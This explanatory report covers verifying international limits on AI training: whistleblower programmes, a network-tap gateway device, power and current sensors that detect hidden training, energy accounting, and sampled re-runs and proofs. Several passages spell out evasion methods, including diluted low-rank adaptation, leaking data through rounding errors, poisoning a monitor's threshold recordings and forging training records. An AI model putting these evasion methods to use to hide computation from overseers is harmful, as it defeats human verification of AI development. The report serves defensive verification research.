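Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined state could evade them. They put more weight on three methods that use what people know: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three could reveal a hidden data centre, a false declaration or a tampered chip. They need little new technology, so states could introduce them quickly.

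Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when many people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built the data centres, maintained them or supplied the parts. If 500 people know about a violation and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. With 50 people, it is about 22%.

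A state would try to limit how many people know about the project and how likely each is to report it, by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. In a country where informers face prison or worse, the chance that any one person reports may be close to zero. AI may also weaken these methods, since a project that automates its programming and research needs fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still be needed, such as managers and the workers who build and repair data centres.

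**Whistleblower programmes.** An employee can report a false declaration only after learning what the employer declared. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that staff could read some declarations in confidence and meet the Verifier regularly in person. If all staff attended these meetings, attendance would not identify anyone as an informer. Programmes could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, offers informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Rahman reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would apply the same model to violations of chip export rules. A national programme has trouble reaching insiders in another state's secret project, so an agreement would need the host government to let the Verifier in.

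People could also use such a programme to leak trade secrets, and a reward might tempt someone to invent a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping reports private and limiting them to a narrow set of agreed questions.

**Interviews.** Unlike whistleblowers, interviewees may reveal something by accident. Inspectors could question technicians separately about when a hall opened or how many servers they had installed, then compare the answers with each other and with the records. The method depends on access to the right people and on how well they can lie. More reliable lie detection would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

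A right to interview people does little to help inspectors if the interviewees fear their own government. In 2002, for example, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, inside or outside the country. At first, the scientists they approached would speak only with an Iraqi official present.

**National intelligence.** Spying, intercepting messages and hacking do not require the host country's consent, so they are the main hope for finding a site that a government is determined to hide. Nuclear inspectors have relied heavily on such intelligence, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They would leave spying to states, because an international body with its own spies would expose every member to a new risk. Smaller countries could rely on the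 United States and China to watch each other.

Other governments cannot easily check evidence from intelligence agencies. An agency may lose its source if it explains how it found a data centre, but without an explanation rivals have to take its word. The United States justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly with a defector's account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, which he later admitted he had made up. Spying can also serve as cover for theft, since an agency that breaks into a company's network to look for undeclared training could copy the model.

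Inspections partly avoid this problem, because a state could give the Verifier an address without revealing its source. Inspectors could then check whether the building contained AI chips. If the host refused them entry, other parties might treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

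## Can outside instruments show what a data centre is computing?

Once a Verifier has found a data centre and counted its chips, it still has to learn what the chips are doing. The chips' own reports are useful only if the Verifier trusts the hardware. Instruments outside the chip avoid much of that problem. Technicians could fit them to chips already in service, and engineers could keep them simple and design them for security from the start.

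Baker and colleagues consider network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable, and analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as electric current. Both give only indirect evidence of a chip's work, so their results have a margin of error. They think these instruments would best suit an agreement that can tolerate a small share of computing going undeclared. An agreement is more likely to tolerate this in its early years, before better algorithms make small amounts of computation more dangerous. The smallest margins of error might require a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

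### A recorder at the boundary

Network taps would reveal the most if they were placed between the chips, because chips training a model together constantly exchange data. But the parts that carry this traffic are proprietary, and some share a package with the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the Verifier would also need the keys. A tap on the data centre's external cables would reveal less but be much easier to install.

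*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed design for such a tap, called the Secure Gateway Device. It would sit just behind the equipment that decrypts incoming traffic, and all data between the AI chips and the outside world would have to go through it. A large site would probably need several, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

Data travel in packets, each with a header, which contains addresses and other technical details, and a payload, which contains the message. The device does three things to outgoing packets:

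1. It overwrites the parts of the header that a sender can choose freely. A customer's computer that chose port number 5000 or 5001 for each connection, for example, could send one hidden bit each time. At 1,000 connections a second, that would add up to about 10 megabytes a day.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot send signals through the gaps between them.
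3. It computes hashes of the payloads, the same kind of short fingerprint that a chip uses to identify its software, and sends only these to the Verifier.

Incoming packets go through much the same process. The Prover stores the full data. The Verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the Prover must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the recorded work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

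The design does not require either side to trust the other's processors. The Verifier's processor computes the hashes. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the Prover a copy of everything that processor sends, so the Prover can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building. The splitter divides the light and has no electronics to reprogram. To stop the Verifier's processor from signalling through timing, the Prover adds a device that releases the hashes at regular intervals, and the Verifier uses another splitter to check that this device has not altered them.

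The random numbers for the headers come from a digital coin flip. Each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side can control the result, and it is random as long as at least one side chose at random.

Hashes could still reveal short messages. Nobody can reverse a hash, but the Verifier could compute the hashes of likely messages and look for a match. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, drawn from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token, the Verifier could identify the token by hashing the whole vocabulary. The designers calculate that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over many packets.

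The designers estimate that a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation would send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every token leaves in its own 200-byte message. A demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

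Nobody has yet tested the complete device. A software simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans headers at 100 gigabits a second, so speed may not be the main obstacle.

The more serious problem is that an operator could hide information in the model's answers. Identical calculations can give slightly different results on AI chips because of rounding, so anyone who reruns the work has to accept small deviations. The designers estimate that an operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

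200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, an operator could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips do nothing but answer questions and that the operator controls all the answers. Software that gives exactly the same result every time for the same input would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for its own models. An operator could also send data by faking breakdowns and choosing when each one cuts off an answer, but this would leak far less, about a thousand bits a day, or roughly one text message.

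Even a text message could matter if it contained the result of a secret research project. The device stops the bulk export of results from hidden computation inside the data centre, but it does not stop the computation itself or restrict hidden information coming in. It also works only if data cannot leave another way, such as by radio, through signals on the power lines or on a disk that someone carries out. The designers leave the question of taps inside the cluster to future work. A Verifier would therefore also want evidence of the chips' activity, and electricity use is an obvious source.

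### Recognising training from its power use

Each round of training starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes some data. A backward pass then works out the changes to the weights, which takes about twice as much computation, and the weights are updated. Inference consists only of forward passes. Each stage draws power differently, so software can learn to recognise training from its power use, without seeing the data or the weights.

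Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about itself. They recorded nine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A classifier trained on all but one of the undisguised workloads classified the remaining one correctly 97.6% of the time on average. A classifier trained on eight of the chip models also worked almost perfectly on the ninth.

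Telemetry is cheap, but it is not really an outside instrument. An operator who controls the software could invent readings or replay old ones, so Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on hardware that prevents this.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that dependence by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe measures the magnetic field around the cables, which varies with the current, and the operator cannot change its readings without changing the chip's work. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the weight update. The probe took about 10 million readings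 a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one in 256.

A Verifier might prefer one meter for a whole building to a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this option on simulated data. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls. This rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the paper's detector tracks it with a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone as its pitch changes. In five-minute recordings, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without such a run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

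An honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day at that rate, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. The simulation also gave the main training run 90% of the peak power available for AI work, so the results do not show whether a meter could detect an operator who diverted a tenth of the chips. Grid operators already regard these swings in power as a problem, so data centres have a legitimate reason to smooth them out, which could weaken the signal.

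### Operators who disguise their training

Accuracy on ordinary work is a poor guide to how well these methods would detect cheating, so all three studies also tested disguised training. The table compares the results. For the first two instruments, the last column covers types of disguise that were not in the classifier's training data.

| Instrument | Tested on | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
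|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | 97.6% classified correctly | 92% detected on average, 43% for the hardest type |
| Current probe | One H200 | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three types, 48% to 88% for the fourth |
| Site power meter | Simulation only | At least 96% of training detected | For the hardest type, 27% of five-minute recordings, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

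Rahman and Tajdari took turns playing the operator and the Verifier. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. In the last round, the operator had a copy of the previous classifier. In one disguise, the operator put four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second recordings, so that other work took up most of each one. In another, the operator ran the classifier alongside the training and switched to other work whenever the classifier began to flag the training. These disguises evaded the old classifier up to 94% of the time. The new classifier, trained on examples of them, detected them all. This suggests that a Verifier should keep its classifier secret and update it often.

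Diluted low-rank adaptation was the hardest disguise to detect in both experiments on real chips. Low-rank adaptation is further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. In the diluted version, the operator hides each brief update among long stretches of inference. Rahman and Tajdari detected this only 43% of the time when the disguise was not in their classifier's training data. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the short dip in current during an update. However, they designed the rule for this disguise, so an operator who knew about the rule might find a way to hide the dip.

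How much this weakness matters depends on the agreement. Low-rank adaptation changes an existing model and is impractical for training a frontier model from scratch, so it would be little use to a state trying to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP. It would be more useful for removing a model's safeguards or breaking a ban on further training.

Disguises can also slow training and use extra power. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, they cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model. Some of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises made the rest of the computer work harder, which the AI chip's telemetry did not show but an ordinary smart plug at the wall did. The desktop machine they tested used 68 to 80 watts beyond what the chip reported during normal AI work, and 180 to 230 watts beyond it during some of the disguised runs.

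Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises at the level of a whole site, and only one defeated their method. The operator varied the amount of work in each training step so widely that the rhythm disappeared from 73% of the five-minute recordings. Combining a day's recordings still revealed at least 87% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The disguise didn't slow the chips, but it made training less efficient. In small experiments, the operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. If the same were true of large models, the ten thousand H100s in the earlier examples would need about 1.9 to 3.7 months to train a model that normally takes one month.

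### Comparing a chip with its declaration

A classifier that recognises training has to work for every kind of chip, honest work and disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tries a simpler approach that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, the Verifier records the current while the chip does it, and software then raises an alarm if the current differs from that recording.

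Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electrical current drawn by one H200 chip. The declared activity was inference (answering questions with a small language model) and idle time. Kimpson hid training in five ways, including alternating it with the declared activity and running it alongside on spare capacity. The detection software flagged at least 99.9% of five-second recordings of hidden training. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The software detected every episode, typically within three seconds.

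It also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms during that half-hour, which is too short to establish a low rate. The true rate while the chip is busy could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for a single chip.

The method also depends on good recordings, and Kimpson showed several ways in which they could go wrong. The software learns what declared work looks like from one set of recordings. A second set determines the alarm threshold, which is how unusual the current has to be before the software reacts. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle. This made the monitor useless, but an inspector would notice the problem. When idle time was missing from only the first set, the software classed idle time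 as unusual and raised its threshold to allow for it. It then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so the monitor appeared to be working normally.

An operator could cause a similar failure deliberately. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, and the software stopped detecting the best-hidden training run. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an undisguised run would have found nothing wrong. Kimpson concludes that inspectors should supervise the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. They should also record on several days, because in one trial, software that had learned from a few minutes of recordings on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

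Classifiers have a similar weakness on unfamiliar workloads. Kimpson tested two that Gargiulo and Kulp published. One caught every training run that Kimpson hid on spare capacity, but also classified all honest processing of users' prompts as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed the best-hidden run completely. A Verifier would not have known in advance which of the two would fail, or how.

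An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The alarm also sounded for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such alarms to the anomalies that nuclear inspectors investigate, which may turn out to be honest mistakes. Such alarms would be manageable if operators declared a few predictable tasks, but a commercial data centre runs many models for many customers, and Kimpson did not test how many recordings that would require. The experiment also used a model with only 168 million weights on one chip, and it did not test disguises adapted to the monitor.

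### Accounting for every joule

The methods so far identify the type of work, but enforcing a cap on computation also requires measuring the amount. Compute accounting compares the work an operator has declared with the total its chips appear to have done, and any difference may be hidden work. Every operation uses some energy, so power meter readings can put an upper bound on that difference.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the limit for Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. They assumed an accurate meter and a Verifier who had already confirmed that the declared work took place. The difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. It depends on the number format, the voltage and even the numbers themselves, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. An operator could claim that the declared work used a lot of energy,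 actually do it cheaply, and spend the difference on something else. It could do the same with overhead, the power that the chip uses even when it is not calculating. In simplified form:

hidden operations ≤ (doubt about declared work + doubt about overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Both doubts are in joules. Consider one A100 over ten seconds. It can perform at most 3.12 × 10^15 operations in that time with 16-bit numbers, and suppose that its owner declares 42% of this, or 1.31 × 10^15. Kimpson and colleagues found that each declared operation could use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and that overhead could vary by 41.2 watts. The Verifier then has the following doubts:

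declared work: 1.31 × 10^15 × 1.09 × 10^−12 ≈ 1,430 joules

overhead: 41.2 × 10 ≈ 410 joules

The operator could therefore have spent about 1,840 joules on hidden work without using more energy than an honest run might. The cheapest operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured used 0.51 picojoules each, so that energy would allow 3.6 × 10^15 hidden operations, or 116% of the chip's capacity with 16-bit numbers. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast and is free for 58% of the time. A declared share of 42% is the worst case for the Verifier, because a lower share would leave less uncertainty about energy use for the operator to exploit, and a higher one would leave less free time.

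Those lowest-energy operations multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing. To test something closer to useful work, Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a trained language model, converted to 8-bit numbers, on real text. They tested two versions, and the one that used less energy needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, each unexplained joule allows only about 4 × 10^11 operations, a fifth as many as with zeros. The 1,840 joules would allow 7.3 × 10^14 operations, or 23% of the chip's capacity.

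The higher figure is justified only if the hidden work resembles one of the two versions Kimpson and colleagues tested, or if the Verifier has other evidence that the work would use at least as much energy. They do not present the figure as a minimum for all useful computation. A state might design its software to use less energy, so a cautious Verifier would have to keep the lower figure.

More information would lower the limit. The table shows the largest share of the chip's capacity that could go to hidden work without the meter being able to rule it out, if the operator chose the level of declared work that best hid it. Each row adds information to that in the rows above.

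| What the Verifier knows | Possible hidden work |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy that the declared work should have used, from rerunning it | 34% |
| That hidden work uses at least 2.53 picojoules per operation | 7.1% |
| That the chip was active throughout, which narrows the range for overhead | 5.9% |

Lowering the limit from 116% to 34% requires the Verifier to know the chip's clock speed, because the energy used per operation depends on the chip's voltage, which varies with clock speed. A power meter measures neither, and without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 100%. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed, but no method is ready for use. The 34% figure also assumes that the Verifier's own chips use almost the same energy as the operator's. Energy use on three more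 A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, but nobody has tested this across different types of chip.

These are upper limits that real operators may not be able to reach, so Kimpson and colleagues also built an actual cheat. An honest run did its declared work on numbers that took a lot of energy to process. The cheating run did the same amount of declared work on numbers that took less energy, and filled the spare time with hidden 8-bit operations until the two runs used about the same energy. It hid the equivalent of 41% of the chip's capacity. The hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, so the cheat would have hidden much less if they had done useful work.

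If the best figure, 5.9%, also applied to the ten thousand H100s in the earlier examples, the operator could still hide about 5 × 10^22 operations a day. That would add up to 10^24 in about 20 days and 10^25 in six and a half months. At a site of this size, power accounting at its best would therefore help enforce a cap of 10^26 or more, but not a ban at 10^24.

A real data centre would be harder to measure than a single A100. A meter on the building's supply would also pick up cooling and losses in power conversion, making the overhead more uncertain. The operator could divide its declared work among thousands of chips in whatever way left the most room for hidden work, and Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out the limit for that case. They also read the energy from the A100's own counter, whereas a Verifier would need a separate meter.

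### Permitted training with forbidden contents

Suppose an agreement allows training runs below 10^25 FLOP but forbids training on data about dangerous pathogens. A run on weather records and a run on virus genomes could draw power in the same pattern and use the same total energy, so power readings would not reliably tell them apart. Baker and colleagues judge that even a reliable way to distinguish training from inference would be too coarse to establish any of the four claims a Verifier has to check. Power readings cannot even show that a model learned anything, because Kimpson's monitor responded the same way to ordinary training runs and to runs that discarded every weight update.

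Sensors can pick up information that the operator is entitled to keep secret. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a model's structure and weights from physical signals. A Prover would have good reason to object if a rival's probe sent detailed recordings abroad. Baker and colleagues would instead analyse such data confidentially on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers secured by both sides. A meter that takes readings less often would probably also reveal less, and the simulated site meter needed only two readings a second.

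The Secure Gateway Device comes closer to showing what is being computed because it records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of everything that enters and leaves. If the training data arrived through it, the Prover could not later substitute a harmless set without producing different hashes. But the hashes alone do not show what the data were. To find out, someone would have to examine the data, the code and the weights, which the Prover most wants to protect.

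## How can a declared training run or model be checked without revealing it?

A state could show it had followed the rules by giving its rival the weights, training data and code of its models, but no government is likely to do so. It might instead accept a check that repeats a small part of the declared work on a trusted cluster. The Verifier would learn whether the declaration was true, and the files would stay on site.

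### Re-running a sample

Suppose a Prover declares that it trained a model with 10^25 FLOP on a particular collection of text. The check has five steps:

1. During training, the Prover saves the state of the model at regular intervals. Engineers call these saved states checkpoints, and they need them anyway to restart a run after a breakdown.
2. The Prover computes hashes of the code, the data and every checkpoint and gives the Verifier only the hashes. This is a commitment. The Verifier cannot read the files from it, but the Prover can no longer change a file without changing its hash.
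3. The Verifier picks some segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. The Prover brings the files for those segments to the trusted cluster. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the result with the second.
5. The cluster reports a pass or a fail.

The Prover has to commit before the Verifier chooses. Otherwise it could prepare honest records for the chosen segments and invent the rest.

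A single short hash can cover millions of files. The Prover builds a Merkle tree by hashing each file, then hashing the hashes in pairs, and repeating this until one hash remains. To show later that a particular file was in the collection, the Prover supplies the file and the hashes along its branch, about 20 for a million files.

Baker and colleagues would divide control of the cluster between the two sides. The Verifier supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust their result. The Prover guards the space around them, where it can search the operators for storage devices as they leave, restrict outgoing messages and block radio signals with a metal enclosure. If the cluster reported one bit for each of 300 segments, it would release about as much information as 40 characters of text, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits.

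The idea goes back to 2021, when Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning" as a way for developers to show that they had trained a model. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted it to rules on large training runs and suggested that the chips themselves log some values, which the re-run would have to reproduce. That same year, Choi and colleagues studied ways to fake the records. Since then, researchers have learned much more about why a re-run can differ from the original, and cryptographers have begun to prove computations on models with billions of weights.

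### How many segments are enough?

If a fraction p of the segments is false and the Verifier draws n of them independently at random, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, the probability is about 95%, using the same arithmetic as in the search for missing chips. The formula does not depend on the total number of segments, so the Verifier can check a smaller share of a longer run.

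If the Prover divides its run of 10^25 FLOP into 10,000 segments, 300 of them contain 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A trusted cluster of a thousand H100s would need about nine days to repeat them. If the Prover used 100,000 segments instead, repeating 300 would take less than a day, but the Prover would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. At one terabyte each, the 100,000 checkpoints would fill hard drives worth about €1.8 million, using the price assumed earlier for storing a network tap's records.

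Drawing a false segment helps only if the re-run exposes it. If that happens with probability d, the chance of catching the Prover becomes:

1 − (1 − pd)^n

With the same 300 draws, the chance of detecting a false segment is 78% if a re-run exposes half of all false segments, and 26% if it exposes a tenth. If the Prover has found a forgery that always passes, d is zero and no number of draws will expose it. A strict comparison can also fail honest segments, and a test that wrongly failed 1% of them would produce about three false alarms in 300 draws.

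Random draws are also unlikely to catch a single large lie. A Prover might hide a model's origin by joining the start of one training run to the end of another. Only the segment at the join would be false, and if there were 10,000 segments, 300 draws would have a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding low-compute tests that cover every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights between checkpoints.

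### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it processes together. Because of rounding, the order can slightly change the result. That tiny difference can tip the choice between two almost equally likely words, and all the text that follows may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found this effect especially pronounced in models that reason at length before answering. According to Thinking Machines'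 *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services give varying answers even when the model must always choose the most likely next word. In one of the company's experiments, the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts.

One response is to measure how large the differences are. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the way in which a language model picks its words. The model gives each possible next token a score, the software adds random noise to the scores, and the token with the highest total wins. The noise comes from a starting number, or seed. If the Prover discloses the seed, the Verifier can recreate the noise, run the recorded answer through the declared model and see which token should have won at each position. It then calculates:

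gap = total for the token that should have won − total for the token on record

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same. If the totals are 12.40 and 12.38, the difference could easily come from rounding. If they are 12.40 and 9.40, the Prover probably used another model or setting. The Verifier can process a recorded answer all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

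Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups per model. In some set-ups the operator was honest but used different chips or software, while in others the operator broke the declaration slightly. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest. If the operator had compressed the weights to 4 bits each, 300 tokens were enough to tell the difference almost perfectly. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect in the two smaller models.

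The method was weaker when the Verifier had to allow for several kinds of chip. For the largest model, the normal differences between A100s and H200s hid the smallest violation, a slight increase in the randomness of the answers. The Verifier could detect this violation when it used the same type of chip and software as the Prover.

A test that averages over thousands of tokens works well against an operator who changes every answer, but it could miss one who falsifies one answer in a hundred, because the honest answers would dilute the evidence. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive version, in which the Prover records compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activity. This version needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But the fingerprints show only that the declared model could have processed the text, so a Prover could write any text and compute valid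 fingerprints afterwards.

Companies have their own reasons to develop such checks, such as catching bugs. In 2025, a bug in one of Anthropic's services went unnoticed for weeks, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness in AI inference is deterministic. Two widely used open-source programs, without modification, gave results identical to the last bit on repeated runs as long as five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one number per step.

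The exception was software that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, which Cankaya found in only a few programs for compressed models. Two physical chips of the same type gave identical results, so the Verifier does not need the Prover's own chip.

The Verifier may not need the same type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of an Nvidia chip. In one attention block, a basic component of a language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. For the other main component, it exactly matched the results from four types of Nvidia chip. A Verifier that distrusts the Prover's hardware could therefore check the work on processors from a supplier it trusts.

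Imitating a chip is slow, but checking only a sample of records keeps the work small. Cankaya considers a check of 3,200 records, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. Three server processors could do the arithmetic in a day, but imitating the rounding as well would take at least 30. These estimates may be optimistic, because an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed thought that imitating an AI chip would cost around 10,000 times as much as using one.

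When answers must match exactly, a single answer is sufficient evidence, so d in the formula rises to almost 1 for any change that affects the numbers. Exact matching also leaves no room to hide messages in rounding errors, which was the main weakness of the network tap. Rounding errors also reveal some information about the chip's other work, because they often change in the other answers when an operator secretly adds a request to a batch.

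They do not always change, however. In Cankaya's tests, batch size did not affect how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the contents of the other requests never made a difference. DeepSeek's newest software removes the influence of batch size, so its answers cannot reveal a hidden request. An agreement might have to require software whose rounding depends on batch size.

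Cankaya tested only inference on Nvidia chips. The imitation program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most leading models. However, repeated runs of several such models on real chips did match. Training is harder to reproduce because the software for the backward pass more often adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Developers of leading models already prefer alternatives that avoid this, so exact re-runs of training look feasible, but Cankaya has not tested them.

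*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes another way to match training runs. The trainer gives an auditor a log of its rounding, which the auditor uses to repeat the whole run. Both store their weights in Merkle trees. If the final results differ, they compare the weights at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of the half where the disagreement began, and so on. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons identify the first disputed step. Repeating a whole run is too expensive for the largest models, but the same search could help settle a dispute over a sampled segment.

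### Records that match but mislead

A perfect match proves that the declared code and data produce the declared result, but not that the Prover obtained its model that way. Baker and colleagues describe a Prover that hides finished weights inside its "training data" and writes code that copies them into the model a little at a time. Every segment would pass the check, no matter how exactly the cluster repeated it.

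There are several ways to make such forgeries harder:

- The two sides could generate random numbers together that set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. A forgery that depends on a carefully arranged sequence would then fail.
- The Verifier could insist that the code has the form of ordinary training, in which each step adjusts the weights according to the model's errors, and recalculate some adjustments with its own software.
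- A model usually does better on data it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no sign of this, the Prover may not have trained it on the declared data.
- If the Verifier has accounted for all the Prover's chips, the Prover has little spare computation with which to construct a forgery.

Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. A random order is also impossible when the model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. The Verifier would then have to examine how the model produced the data.

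A Prover could also disguise forbidden training data, for example by encoding virus genomes as harmless-looking text. Inside the trusted cluster, the Verifier could check whether the mix of words looks normal, trace a random sample to public collections or sellers, or have an AI model read it. None of these checks is conclusive. Legitimate data might look suspicious because they are in an unusual language or are a new kind of synthetic data, and someone could have planted the forbidden sequences in a public collection years earlier.

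### Proof without a re-run

A zero-knowledge proof would let the Prover demonstrate a result without showing its files to anyone, even on a trusted cluster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for neural networks. The Prover first commits to the weights and writes the computation as a long list of equations in whole numbers. For functions that are hard to express as equations, the Prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

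The Prover then has to convince the Verifier that the equations hold without the Verifier checking them all. Much of a neural network's computation is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck reduces a claim about such a sum to a series of short rounds. In each round, the Verifier sends a random number and the Prover replies with a small formula that has to agree with its previous reply. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A Prover that starts with a false total will almost certainly contradict itself before the end.

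Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes a lot of computation. The table gives figures that Xia and colleagues collected from published systems. The systems differ in hardware and level of security, so the figures show only the rough scale.

| Task | Weights in the model | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 2,048-token prompt | 13 billion | 13 minutes on one A100 |
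| Writing text | 270 million | 1 minute for 86 tokens, without AI chips |
| Writing text | 31 billion | 1 second for 53 tokens on one H100 |
| One step of low-rank adaptation | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes on one A100 |
| Main operations in one 512-token test of a trained model's performance | 13 billion | About 2 minutes on one A100 |

The 53 tokens a second reported by the company Attestable suggests that proofs of inference are becoming practical for mid-sized models. Proofs of training are much further behind. Proving a step of low-rank adaptation, a light form of further training, takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. Xia and colleagues measured a larger difference, 5,000 to 11,000 times, for a model with 7 billion weights. Even at 1,000 times, proving a month-long training run would occupy the same chips for more than 80 years.

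Memory is another obstacle. In one test, a fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights fit on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory but not on one with 40.

Xia and colleagues suggest that developers could commit to their intermediate results during training and later prove only a random sample of them. This is similar to recomputation, but uses proofs instead of a trusted cluster. One existing system commits to results during further training and repeats the samples on protected hardware. It slowed training by 11% to 36%, and for a model with 14 billion weights it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

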